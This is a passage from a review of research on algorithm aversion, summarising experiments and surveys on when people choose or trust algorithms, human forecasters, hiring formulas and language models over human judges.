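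People who receive no feedback do not always favour the algorithm. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some learned that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour either source. Antoniou's model separates beliefs about ability from a plain dislike of algorithms. In theory the two could cancel out, but the data showed no sign of that.

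### Whose errors are larger

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people would choose an algorithm with a large enough advantage even after seeing it err. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) tested this in two experiments, and a later version expanded the series. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster for a statistical prediction task after learning how large an error one of them had made. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. In the later version, people who learned that both had made the same error did not abandon the AI.

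The experiments also tested which benchmark people use to judge an AI. Participants turned against the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected of an AI. The delegation rule predicts this, since only the difference between the human's accuracy and the AI's should matter.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the large state study, where many people chose not to use the model even though its errors were about half the size of the participants'. The form of the feedback may explain the difference. People can easily compare two error figures, but after watching ten forecasts they have to rely on an impression, and participants in the state study had an exaggerated impression of the model's errors.

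The kind of error may also matter. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied mistakes so obvious that even people with little expertise recognise them. As the title indicates, such mistakes put people off human forecasters too.

People also judge an error partly by whether the decision-maker is the usual one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 594 people a story about college admissions. In the story, a state commission took 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who later failed to graduate, and asked either an admissions officer or an algorithm to identify those 30. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of them. Half of the participants read that human officers were the normal method, and half read that algorithms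 were. A second study gave 605 people a similar story about finding faulty loudspeakers. The table shows how many participants recommended future use of the decision-maker that had made the errors.

| Story and usual method | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans usual | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms usual | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 48% | 6% |
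| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 7% | 31% |

Much of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be aversion to whatever is new. Averaged over both versions of the story, though, the human who erred still led by about 21 points in admissions and 9 points with loudspeakers, and participants always rated the algorithm's errors as more serious. Some of the preference for the usual method may also be reasonable. The story described it as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to the system, which suggests that it works tolerably well and would be hard to replace. Participants didn't learn how the other method would have done on the same test.

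### Whether an algorithm can learn from its mistakes

An error is weaker evidence of future performance if the decision-maker is likely to improve. Participants in the 2015 studies rated the model better than the human at weighing information consistently, but rated the human better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If the human were in fact more likely to improve, it would be rational to count past errors more heavily against the model.

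Participants were right that the model would not improve, since it was a fixed formula, but the humans did not improve much either. In the large state study, the practice forecasts of people who saw both forecasters were off by an average of 8.3 ranks, and the later paid forecasts of all participants were also off by 8.3. A manager might learn more over years than someone does in ten rounds, but experts' poor record against formulas gives little reason to assume so.

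In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. Participants who had evidence that an algorithm could learn trusted it more and, when the choice had real consequences, chose it more often. The evidence was a performance record that improved over time in some studies and only a name that implied learning in others.

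Reich and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues, who asked participants to forecast the number of calls to a call centre. People relied more on an algorithm when they watched it improve from one trial to the next.

An improving record gives people good reason to expect higher accuracy in future, so responding to it is not a bias. A name that suggests the algorithm learns is weaker evidence. If the algorithm does learn, the name corrects the mistaken belief that it doesn't, but an employer could give the same name to a formula that never changes.

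Honeycutt and Nourani (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, report three experiments in which participants gave a system feedback on its output. When the task had an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Neither fell when the feedback was a matter of opinion. Perhaps correcting a system draws attention to its errors. If so, asking recruiters to mark a formula's mistakes could make them trust it less even as it gets better.

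### Conversations with language models

Unlike a regression formula, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people still notice how often such an adviser is right. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

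The model's record affected how often it persuaded students. When the model disagreed with a student, the always-right version persuaded the student over 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The always-wrong version's rate fell from 56% to 35%. In the fifth conversation, about a question on which students had little confidence, the always-wrong version still persuaded them 61% of the time, despite its four previous errors.

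The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, a helpful history gave the model no advantage. Jones and colleagues report that, overall, persuasion rates with feedback were 67% for helpful models and 21% for unhelpful ones. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for helpful models and 48% for unhelpful ones. People could not tell from the conversations alone which models to trust.

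A later experiment compared language models with human advisers. Participants followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a record of helpful advice increased reliance on the models more than on the humans. This may have the same cause as the 2015 result, even though it looks like the reverse. The experiment compared advisers who were always right with advisers who were right half of the time, so the result could equally mean that a mixed record reduced reliance on the models more. In both cases, people reacted more strongly to an algorithm's record than to a human's. Reliance on the models also began high and fell mainly when they were wrong, much as confidence in the statistical model did.

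People do not always learn more from an AI's errors than from its successes. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to people's reactions to an AI that gave a confidence level with its answers. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The two rates were closer in the standard condition and in a condition with reversed confidence signals. A confident mistake is the clearest sign that an AI is overconfident, so people may have learned most from the most informative events. An average, such as the half-speed updating described earlier, can hide these differences.

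### A single bet and repeated use

Participants in the 2015 studies made one choice after 10 or 15 rounds of practice, which is a short time to judge a forecaster. In the first student study, 61 of the 90 participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. The other 29 did at least as well as the model in their 15 rounds, although the model was better over the long run. Some of them may have had good reason to choose themselves, because their own small sample supported that choice. Hiring outcomes are also hard to predict, so an employer who judged a formula on its first 15 recruits could easily be misled in the same way.

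The timing of an error also affects how much people rely on an algorithm. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which an algorithm made a substantial error either when people had just started using it or after they had used it for a while. An early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. In the Beta-Binomial calculation, an early error also changes a belief more, because the user has less experience to weigh against it. But the final belief does not depend on the order of successes and failures, so the damage should not last once the algorithm has the same overall record as one that erred later. Timing stopped mattering when users had more control over how they used the predictions, a remedy discussed with the experiments on shared control.

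Repeated use may reverse the original asymmetry. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analysed 221,000 decisions by patients about how much insulin to take. Patients used a dosing algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. In a laboratory experiment, feedback shifted people towards humans when they made a single decision, as in the 2015 studies, and towards algorithms when they made repeated decisions. The patients were managing their own illness and had a dosing algorithm available, so they may differ from people who are new to an algorithm. But the laboratory result suggests that the number of decisions matters in itself.

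Insulin users find out within hours whether a dose was right. An employer may wait a year to learn whether a recruit was a good choice, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Rejected applicants see even less of how a hiring formula performs, because they know only their own result and can't tell whether it was a mistake. They have to judge the formula mostly by its reputation and what the employer tells them, so their position is closer to that of the participants who bet without seeing any forecasts.

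## Experiments on hiring and admission decisions

Real hiring records seldom show whether a manager or a formula chose better, because they contain no performance data for rejected applicants. Researchers therefore set up small artificial labour markets in which they know how good every candidate is. They can then check whether people prefer the decision-maker that chooses better.

### Advice about a misleading test

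Selection tests often reward something the employer doesn't care about. *Achieving More With Less*, an earlier article from the team behind the first study below, gives the example of reading speed. Suppose each point of reading speed adds half a point to a candidate's test score. One candidate scores 82 with a reading speed of 20, and another scores 78 with a reading speed of 8. Without the points from reading speed, the first would have scored 72 and the second 74, so an employer who wants ability should hire the second. A statistical model makes this correction by giving reading speed a negative weight, but people don't make it unaided. In three experiments with 357 participants, they showed a substantial preference for the candidate with the unfair advantage.

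Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer (2024), in *Algorithms in selection decisions*, asked whether people would accept help with selection decisions. In five online studies with 1,077 participants, people failed to correct for an irrelevant attribute on their own. Advice from either an algorithm or a human improved their decisions. Most participants said they preferred human advisers, but in the actual selection tasks they tended to rely on algorithms just as much, except when they had to choose between the two, in which case they picked the human.

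The forecasting research described earlier found the same split between choosing a source and using its advice. Recruiters who receive an algorithm's advice may well use it, even if they would have chosen a colleague's advice instead. Rabinovitch and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of advice were equally useful, so participants who picked the human may have lost little by it. In the next experiment, keeping the human had a disadvantage.

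### A labour market with a known right answer

In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2022; final version published in *Management Science* in 2026), Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler recruited 744 people in the US to play workers and 754 to play managers. Workers spent two minutes on each of three tasks: pattern puzzles, counting zeros in grids of digits, and a "job task" that mixed both. Each manager studied the gender and all three scores of 20 workers. The manager then chose whom to hire from each of 20 pairs, knowing only the two workers' gender and their scores on the first two tasks. The right choice was the worker who had done better at the job task. Managers earned £2 if one randomly selected choice was right, and workers earned 50 pence if they got the job.

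The algorithm was a regression equation based on earlier workers' scores:

$$\text{job score} = 0.33 \times \text{puzzles} + 0.39 \times \text{counting} - 0.35\ (\text{if male}) + 2.6$$

The equation deducts points from men because women did better at the job task than men with the same two earlier scores. For example, it predicts 6.26 for a woman who solved 4 puzzles and 6 counting exercises, and 6.24 for a man who solved 5 puzzles and 6 exercises, so she gets the job despite her lower puzzle score.

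The formula made the right choice in 66.9% of pairs and the managers in 55.9%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Accuracy was low for both because Dargnies and colleagues paired workers with similar scores, and in half of the pairs they matched a man and a woman whose scores were almost the same. The better worker was a woman in 62.6% of all pairs, but the formula hired a woman in 84.9% and the managers in 56.1%.

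This result doesn't show how much better formulas are at hiring in general. The managers were novices who had seen 20 workers, while the formula was based on the results of 507. Those 507 included the workers it was later used to evaluate, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it is, though probably not by much when it has only three weights. The job was also unusually easy to describe, since it consisted entirely of two tasks that everyone had already tried. But within this small market, the formula was clearly more accurate than the managers.

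| Who chose | What they knew about the decision | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | The algorithm used gender | 47% |
| Workers | The algorithm ignored gender | 59% |
| Workers | The algorithm used gender, and they saw the equation | 51% |
| Managers | The algorithm used gender | 34% |
| Managers | The same, plus how many of their own hires were right | 50% |
| Managers | The same as the first group of managers, plus the equation | 32% |

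These people knew only that the algorithm used data from at least 200 workers to predict who would do better at the job, and none of them learned how often it was right.

### Why a worker may want the less accurate judge

Dargnies and colleagues call the 53% of workers who preferred the manager "algorithm-averse", while noting that avoiding the algorithm can be rational for some individuals. It can be rational for many of them, because a worker gets 50 pence for being hired, whether or not she deserved it, so she should prefer whichever option gives her the better chance of being hired.

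Let $q$ be the chance that she is the better worker in her pair. If she is, the formula hires her 67% of the time and the manager 56%. If she isn't, they hire her only by mistake, which happens 33% of the time with the formula and 44% with the manager. Her overall chances are

$$\text{formula: } 0.67q + 0.33(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{manager: } 0.56q + 0.44(1-q)$$

A worker has the same chance of getting the job with the formula as with the manager when $q$, the chance that they are the better of the two workers, is one half. A worker with a 20% chance of being the better one gets the job about 40% of the time with the formula and 46% with the manager. One worker in every pair is the worse one, so roughly half of all workers would have a better chance with the manager, even if they knew exactly how accurate each judge was and had no feelings about algorithms. This calculation assumes that each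 judge is equally accurate about everyone. The formula's deduction for men gives men a further reason to avoid it and women a reason to choose it.

Workers' choices partly fit this account. Those who believed their performance ranked ten percentiles higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. Women who expected the algorithm to hire ten more men per hundred than the managers would were about 8 points less likely to choose it, while men with the same expectation were about 4 points more likely to.

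Self-interest helps explain what workers were trying to do, but they were bad at judging whether the managers or the algorithm would hire them more often. When Dargnies and colleagues simulated the hiring decisions, only 50.5% of workers had chosen the option that favoured them, about what random choice would produce. On average, workers expected men to make up 56% of the managers' hires and 52% of the algorithm's, but both leaned towards women.

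The share of workers who chose the algorithm was 12 percentage points higher when it ignored gender, which self-interest does not easily explain. Ignoring gender was bad for women, whom the original formula favoured, yet it had no detectably different effect on women's and men's choices. Dargnies and colleagues take this as a preference for hiring without gender profiling, whoever benefits. That is plausible, but most women probably didn't know that they were giving anything up. Some workers may also have thought that a formula which uses gender must be a poor judge of ability, although ignoring gender only slightly reduced the share of variation in job scores that the equation explained, from 43.6% to 42.7%.

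### Managers who learned how well they had chosen

The managers had no such reason to want a bad judge, because they earned money only for right choices. They could expect to earn £1.34 with the formula and £1.12 with their own choices. Under the delegation rule, a manager who knew this should have delegated unless she valued control at 22 pence or more, which equals 11 points of accuracy. Only 34.1% delegated. The managers decided after finishing all 20 hires, so delegating saved them no effort and meant discarding their finished work.

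Dargnies and colleagues told another group of managers how many of their 20 hires had been right, and whether they had guessed that number too high or too low. In this group, 49.8% delegated. The feedback corrected managers' view of themselves but contained no information about the algorithm, so it changed $h$ in the delegation rule but not $a$. The share of managers who made the choice that would pay them more rose from 35% to 53%.

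The published abstract of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* attributes the effect to managers being overconfident on average. Overconfidence does seem to discourage delegation. Without feedback, managers who overestimated their success more were less likely to delegate. Feedback also had a larger effect on them, by about 3 points for each right hire they had wrongly credited themselves with.

The average manager was hardly overconfident, believing they had made 11.5 right choices out of 20 when they had made 11.2. Men overestimated themselves (11.7 against 11.0), while women's average guess was accurate. The regression implies that feedback made managers about 13 percentage points more likely to delegate even if they had guessed their score exactly, and for them the reason can't be that it corrected a false belief. Perhaps managers who guess 11 out of 20 feel they are being modest, and realize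 they did little better than chance only when the score is confirmed. An employer who wants managers to use a good formula could start by showing them their own record.

Half of the managers kept control even after seeing that record. They may have thought the formula was no better than they were, or they may have wanted to decide for themselves. Dargnies and colleagues did not ask them how accurate they thought the formula was. The survey experiments in the next section come closer to separating these explanations because they tell participants the error rates, including job seekers who choose between hiring systems.

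Disclosing the equation had no significant effect on either managers or workers. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that it may have looked too simple to be any good, or that some participants found it hard to follow. A more basic reason may be that an equation shows which facts count and by how much, but not how often its predictions are right. However, once men could see the deduction, they were no longer worse than women at choosing the judge who would favour them.

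### Applying for a job that a language model will award

Workers in that experiment had no choice about being candidates, but real applicants can decide not to apply if they dislike how an employer makes decisions. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, studied the decision whether to apply with 1,191 people in the UK. Candidates first added pairs of two-digit numbers under a time limit. They then wrote a short application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. A human employer and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored the applications from 1 to 10.

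Each candidate belonged to a group of four and decided whether to apply under four arrangements:

- a human scores the applications alone
- a human scores them after seeing GPT's scores
- GPT scores them after seeing the human's scores
- GPT scores them alone

Candidates who applied earned £16 if they had the highest score in their group and nothing otherwise, while those who did not apply earned a guaranteed £4. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore apply if she thinks her chance of coming first is above 25%, which is also the average candidate's chance. Other candidates' decisions did not affect the odds, because all four written applications were ranked, including those of candidates who chose not to apply.

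Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men when GPT decided alone than when a human did. Because only about a third of candidates applied in the first place, these drops amount to roughly one in seven female applicants and one in ten male applicants.

Irlenbusch and colleagues also looked at who stayed away. In the arithmetic task, candidates had chosen between a fixed 40 pence per right answer and a contest that paid £1.60 per right answer to the best of four and nothing to the others. In the table, "competitive" means those who entered the contest. The figures for competitive men were calculated from the published rates for all men and for non-competitive men.

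| Candidates | Human alone | Human, with GPT's advice | GPT, with human advice | GPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 33% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| All women | 33% | 31% | 30% | 29% |
| Non-competitive men | 20% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| Non-competitive women | 23% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Competitive men | 55% | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| Competitive women | 55% | 55% | 53% | 50% |

Competitive men applied at about the same rate whether a human or an algorithm decided. The candidates who withdrew were non-competitive, and many of them withdrew even when a human was involved in the process. Giving the human the final decision brought back the men in this group but had little or no effect on the women.

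Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that GPT deters women more than men, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Among non-competitive candidates, the fall from human-only to GPT-only evaluation was almost the same for men (4.5 points) and women (4.2 points). The larger overall fall for women comes mostly from competitive women, whose 5.4-point drop was not statistically significant.

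It is hard to say whether the people who withdrew were avoiding a worse judge. Scores were only weakly related to candidates' real arithmetic performance under all four arrangements, and candidates were never told how reliable each arrangement was. They did report the score they expected from each, and those who expected higher scores were generally more likely to apply. General attitudes such as trust in AI made no clear difference across the whole sample. The effect of GPT remained after Irlenbusch and colleagues controlled for expected scores. But the analysis uses the same set of expected scores for a person in all four decisions, so it can't rule out that a candidate skipped the GPT job because she expected GPT in particular to give her a lower score.

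If that was the reason, many women were wrong. Non-competitive women received the best scores of any group when GPT decided alone, yet fewer than one in five of them applied. The competitive men who applied to be judged by a human were no more likely to come first than those who didn't. An employer who switches to a language model could lose some of the applicants the model would have rated highest.

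Each candidate also considered all four arrangements together, which draws attention to their differences. Someone who sees a single job advertisement might not think much about the evaluator, so the effect could be smaller.

Hiding gender had no significant effect in the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, unlike in the one by Dargnies and colleagues. The results may not conflict, because the experiments hid gender from different decision-makers. Dargnies and colleagues removed it only from the algorithm, so the algorithm had the advantage of ignoring gender while the human could still see it. Irlenbusch and colleagues hid it from both the human and GPT, which gave candidates no new reason to prefer either. Their estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points in either direction.

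### Testing an algorithm before promoting or dismissing staff

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, found that letting managers try out an algorithm before asking them to rely on it can make them less willing to use it, even when it forecasts about as well as they do.

The 288 participants were mostly German graduate students and young professionals. They imagined being an executive at a company with hundreds of software engineers and forecast how well ten of these engineers would perform as consultants, on a scale from 1 to 100. In half of the scenarios, the company would promote people above a certain score, and in the other half it would dismiss people below one. Before starting, participants could hand all ten forecasts to an algorithm that used the same eight facts about each employee. More accurate forecasts gave them a better chance of winning a gift voucher. Some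 participants first went through ten practice rounds in which they saw the algorithm's forecast and the employee's real score.

| Decision | Delegated without a test | Delegated after a test |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissal | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |
| Both | 47 of 158 (30%) | 19 of 130 (15%) |

Testing the algorithm halved the share of participants who delegated to it. The algorithm's forecasts were off by 20.0 points on average and the humans' by 20.7, so the errors participants saw in testing reflected the difficulty of forecasting software engineers' performance rather than a bad algorithm. Participants who hadn't tested the algorithm thought it was more accurate than those who had tested it did. Maasland and Weißmüller suggest that people expect software to be nearly perfect and react badly when it isn't.

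The result resembles that of the 2015 MBA forecasting task, on which Maasland and Weißmüller modelled their experiment, although they estimate that their effect is about a third of the size. Here too, lower confidence in the algorithm doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Among participants who trusted the algorithm's forecasts more than human ones, 68% of those who had not tested it delegated dismissals to it, compared with 47% of those who had. For promotions, the figures were 48% and 23%. These groups are small, though, and participants rated their confidence only after they had chosen.

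Unlike in the 2015 task, participants who enjoyed forecasting or slightly preferred their own judgment also lost almost nothing by rejecting the algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that testing lowers delegation, but it is poor evidence that people would refuse an algorithm with a real advantage. The two groups may also have differed in who completed the experiment. Only half of the 574 people it reached finished, and fewer finished in the group with the extra practice rounds. If those who dropped out were the most eager to hand the work to a machine, the comparison exaggerates the effect of testing.

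Maasland and Weißmüller had expected people to delegate dismissals more than promotions, to shift the blame for an unpleasant decision. The difference was small (25% against 21%) and not statistically significant. Testing seemed to matter more for promotions than for dismissals, but this difference wasn't significant either. Nobody lost a job in this experiment, so participants had no real blame to avoid. A manager who faces a dismissed colleague might still want to blame the software.

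The practice rounds had the opposite effect from the feedback that Dargnies and colleagues gave their managers, and the delegation rule explains why. When managers see mistakes, they lower their estimate of whichever made them, themselves or the algorithm. Both kinds of information are accurate, but each covers only one side of the comparison. An employer who wants managers to choose well should show them their own record and the algorithm's on the same cases, preferably as error rates.

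### The effect on women and minorities

People who choose a hiring algorithm may also care about whom it selects. Perkowski (2023), in *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms*, asked around 400 business managers and executives to code and evaluate algorithms for improving a firm's hiring. Most of the algorithms would have greatly improved job performance, but participants were unlikely to recommend them. Participants were half as likely to recommend algorithms that reduced the number of women hired as those that left it unchanged or raised it. This held after Perkowski controlled for the algorithm's effect on job performance.

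Some common explanations of algorithm aversion don't fit these results. Participants had built the algorithms themselves, so they weren't rejecting something they didn't understand. Perkowski also ruled out fear of breaking discrimination law as the cause, and found no similar reaction to algorithms that changed the age or national origin of the people hired. Even a marginal fall in the number of women hired led participants to reject an algorithm.

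Rejecting a more accurate algorithm because it hires too few women counts as algorithm aversion, but a manager who wants both good performance and a fair share of women may think the algorithm does worse overall. She objects to the results, so unlike a control premium, her objection would apply equally to a human recruiter who hired the same people. It would also disappear if the algorithm hired more women, even if its accuracy did not improve.

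*Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 people. Participants were more willing to adopt an algorithm and follow its recommendations when they learned that it led to more women or racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did, and less willing when they learned that it led to fewer.

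People who were told that the algorithm increased the number of women or minorities hired also rated its ability higher, along with its benevolence and integrity. Diversity and perceived accuracy are therefore not fully separate reasons for accepting an algorithm. Someone who believes that human recruiters overlook good female candidates can reasonably infer that an algorithm that hires more women is better at recognising talent. But the number of women hired doesn't by itself show how well anyone will do the job, and people may simply rate a system higher on every quality when they like its results.

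Wanting an algorithm to ignore gender can conflict with wanting it to hire more women. In the labour market that Dargnies and colleagues set up, workers preferred the formula that ignored gender, but removing gender from the formula also removed an advantage for women. Some workers might have chosen differently if they had known how many women each version would hire, as participants in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues did.

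## Survey experiments that state how often the system errs

Dargnies and colleagues did not tell their managers how often the formula was right, but survey researchers can state an error rate for both the human and the algorithm. In most of these studies, the answers have no real consequences, but the researchers can choose any error rates and vary them separately from everything else about the decision.

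### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two options laid out in a table, and a computer picks the features of each option at random. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to have evaluate them. One pair looked like this:

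| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after suggestions from AI |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation of the decision | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | Available | Available |
| Human re-review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

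In one survey experiment, 1,919 job seekers each made eight choices between systems. A computer drew every feature independently, so systems with a human had, on average, the same error rates, explanations and audits as systems without one. Respondents chose 32% of the systems in which AI decided alone and 60% of those in which a human decided after suggestions from AI. Apart from small chance differences in the other features, that gap of 28 percentage points is the effect of the human, not of features such as the explanation.

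The effect is an average, so it does not show what most people want. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents always pick the system with a human, while the other 60 mildly prefer AI alone but act on that preference only when two systems are otherwise identical. Adding a human would then make a system more popular on average, although most respondents would rather not have one. The effect of a feature also depends on the range of values the researchers chose. Cutting errors from 30% to 10% will sway more people than cutting them from 12% to 10%.

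### A human and an algorithm with the same record

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 US adults about either pretrial release or bank loans. In the release scenario, judges or algorithms decided which defendants to jail until trial. Respondents saw three figures for each decision-maker: the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants who were mistakenly jailed. Each figure ranged from 10% to 50%. In the loan scenario, the figures were rates of default and of wrongly refused applications, and ranged from 0% to 10%. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers. About a third of respondents always compared a human with an algorithm, while the others compared two humans or two algorithms.

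The computer drew the performance figures for the human and the algorithm from the same range, so neither performed better on average. Respondents still chose the judge over the algorithm by about 54% to 46%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. In the loan scenario, they chose the bank manager 4.3 points more often than the algorithm.

Bansak and Paulson also calculated how much better the algorithm would have to be for people to choose it as often as the human. From the pairs that compared a human with an algorithm, they estimated the human's lead and how much an improvement in each figure would raise the algorithm's chance of being chosen. In the release scenario, they estimated that people would choose the two equally often if the algorithm's crime rate were 8 points lower than the judge's and everything else were the same. This is one estimate of the control premium, though it comes from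 onlookers and covers only one kind of error.

Performance mattered about equally for both kinds of decision-maker. When respondents chose between a judge and an algorithm, an extra point on the crime rate reduced support for the algorithm about as much as it did for the judge. When they chose between two algorithms, they were slightly less sensitive to crime and mistaken jailing than when they chose between two humans. This is evidence against the idea that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's, at least when they read about those errors as a rate. The asymmetry in the 2015 forecasting studies may occur only when people watch the errors happen.

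Respondents disagreed about how well each kind of decision-maker performs in reality, which the small average lead obscures. After the ten comparisons, Bansak and Paulson asked them which kind was better at keeping crime or defaults low in the real world, and which was fairer.

| Belief about the real world | Release scenario | Loan scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are better on both counts | Chose the human 63% of the time | Chose the human 59% of the time |
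| Algorithms are better on both counts | Chose the algorithm 56% of the time | Chose the algorithm 54% of the time |

Respondents apparently didn't let the figures in the table replace what they already believed. They also rated the human's performance higher, although it was no better. Someone who thinks algorithms do badly in practice may distrust a figure that shows one doing well, in which case part of the 8 points reflects a belief about accuracy rather than a preference for a human. People who believed humans perform better favoured humans more strongly than those who believed algorithms perform better favoured algorithms. This may indicate some preference for humans beyond beliefs about performance, or the first group may just have held its beliefs more firmly. Bansak and Paulson had not planned this comparison in advance, and some respondents may have adjusted their stated beliefs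 to fit the choices they had just made.

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) asked 3,971 people in the US whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a gift card from a coffee shop, a contested traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. Respondents learned that each decision-maker's error rate was high, low or unknown. When both rates were unknown and price and speed were equal, 65% chose the human. If they had done so only because they assumed humans make fewer mistakes, learning that the two were equally accurate should have removed the preference. But the preference hardly changed, with 60% choosing the human when both error rates were low and 64% when both were high.

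But respondents saw error rates in words rather than numbers, and "low" may suggest a different figure for a judge than for a computer program. Also, when one error rate was high and the other low, at least 74% chose the more accurate decision-maker, whether human or program.

Some respondents also accepted lower accuracy in exchange for better terms. At equal prices, 17% chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human with a low one. That share doubled to 34% when the algorithm offered better terms, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300. Inertia also affected choices. Bambauer and Risch assigned each respondent a decision-maker at random and then offered a switch. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those assigned to the algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those assigned to a human switched to it. Some of the apparent preference for humans or algorithms may therefore be reluctance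 to switch.

Bambauer and Risch also found some evidence that people choose a human more often as the stakes rise, which a control premium of fixed value would not explain. Averaged over the other features, 56% of respondents chose the algorithm for the gift card, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine. The bank loan doesn't fit this pattern, since 58% chose the algorithm for it. These decisions differ in much more than their stakes, and people may think a loan decision takes arithmetic and a traffic dispute takes judgment.

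### Which errors people count

Respondents in Bansak and Paulson's survey cared most about crime and defaults, and least about whether the decision-maker made mistakes equally often for white and minority people. In the release scenario, they valued closing a 20-point gap between the two groups' rates of mistaken jailing about as much as lowering both rates by three points. Even the largest possible improvement in fairness, 40 points, would not have made the algorithm as popular as the judge.

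When asked directly, however, 26% of respondents ranked equal treatment of the two groups as the most important goal in release decisions, more than the 20% who chose a low rate of mistaken jailing. Respondents may have wanted to give a respectable answer, or may have overlooked fairness in the tables, where they had to subtract one rate from another to see it.

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 respondents to choose between two algorithms, one more accurate and the other more equal in its treatment of groups. A table showed respondents the gap in accuracy. They chose the more equal algorithm in 53.5% of cases, although it was 5 to 20 points less accurate, and their support for it fell sharply as the gap grew. People will evidently give up some accuracy for fairness when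 they can see both. Because neither option involved a human, the experiment doesn't show whether a fairer algorithm would win over someone who wants a human to decide.

### Whether more errors increase the demand for a human

Job seekers wanted a human involved much more than the onlookers in the US survey did. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or subtracted from the chance that respondents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues chose a system, and how that effect changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The human row combines systems in which AI only made suggestions and systems in which AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who remained.

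| Feature | Effect on choice | Change in the effect as errors rose | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with AI | +27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Human re-review after rejection (appeal) | +15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Human evaluation on request (opt-out) | +12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

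Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants raised the chance that respondents chose a system by 28.5 percentage points, about as much as adding a human did. The published averages imply that an AI deciding alone with a 10% wrongful rejection rate was chosen about as often as a system with a human and a 30% rate. Wang and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons as the rate at which people trade accuracy for human involvement, because an average can combine people who would never make this trade with people who would accept far more wrongful rejections.

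That is larger than the 8 points that Bansak and Paulson found, but the two figures measure different things. The job seekers were choosing who would judge them, not who would judge strangers. The human evaluating them also worked with AI, while the judges and bank managers worked alone, and many people prefer a combination to either one alone. The errors also affect different people, since a wrongful rejection harms the applicant and a crime after release harms someone else.

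Wang and colleagues tested whether the control premium itself grows as errors become more common. The error rate in their table belonged to the whole system, including any human in it, so a system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants with or without a human. Adding a human therefore brought no gain in accuracy at any error rate. This test was narrower than asking whether people want a human more when the AI gets worse and the human doesn't. In that case, some people should switch to the human under the delegation rule, and the large effect of the error rate suggests that many would.

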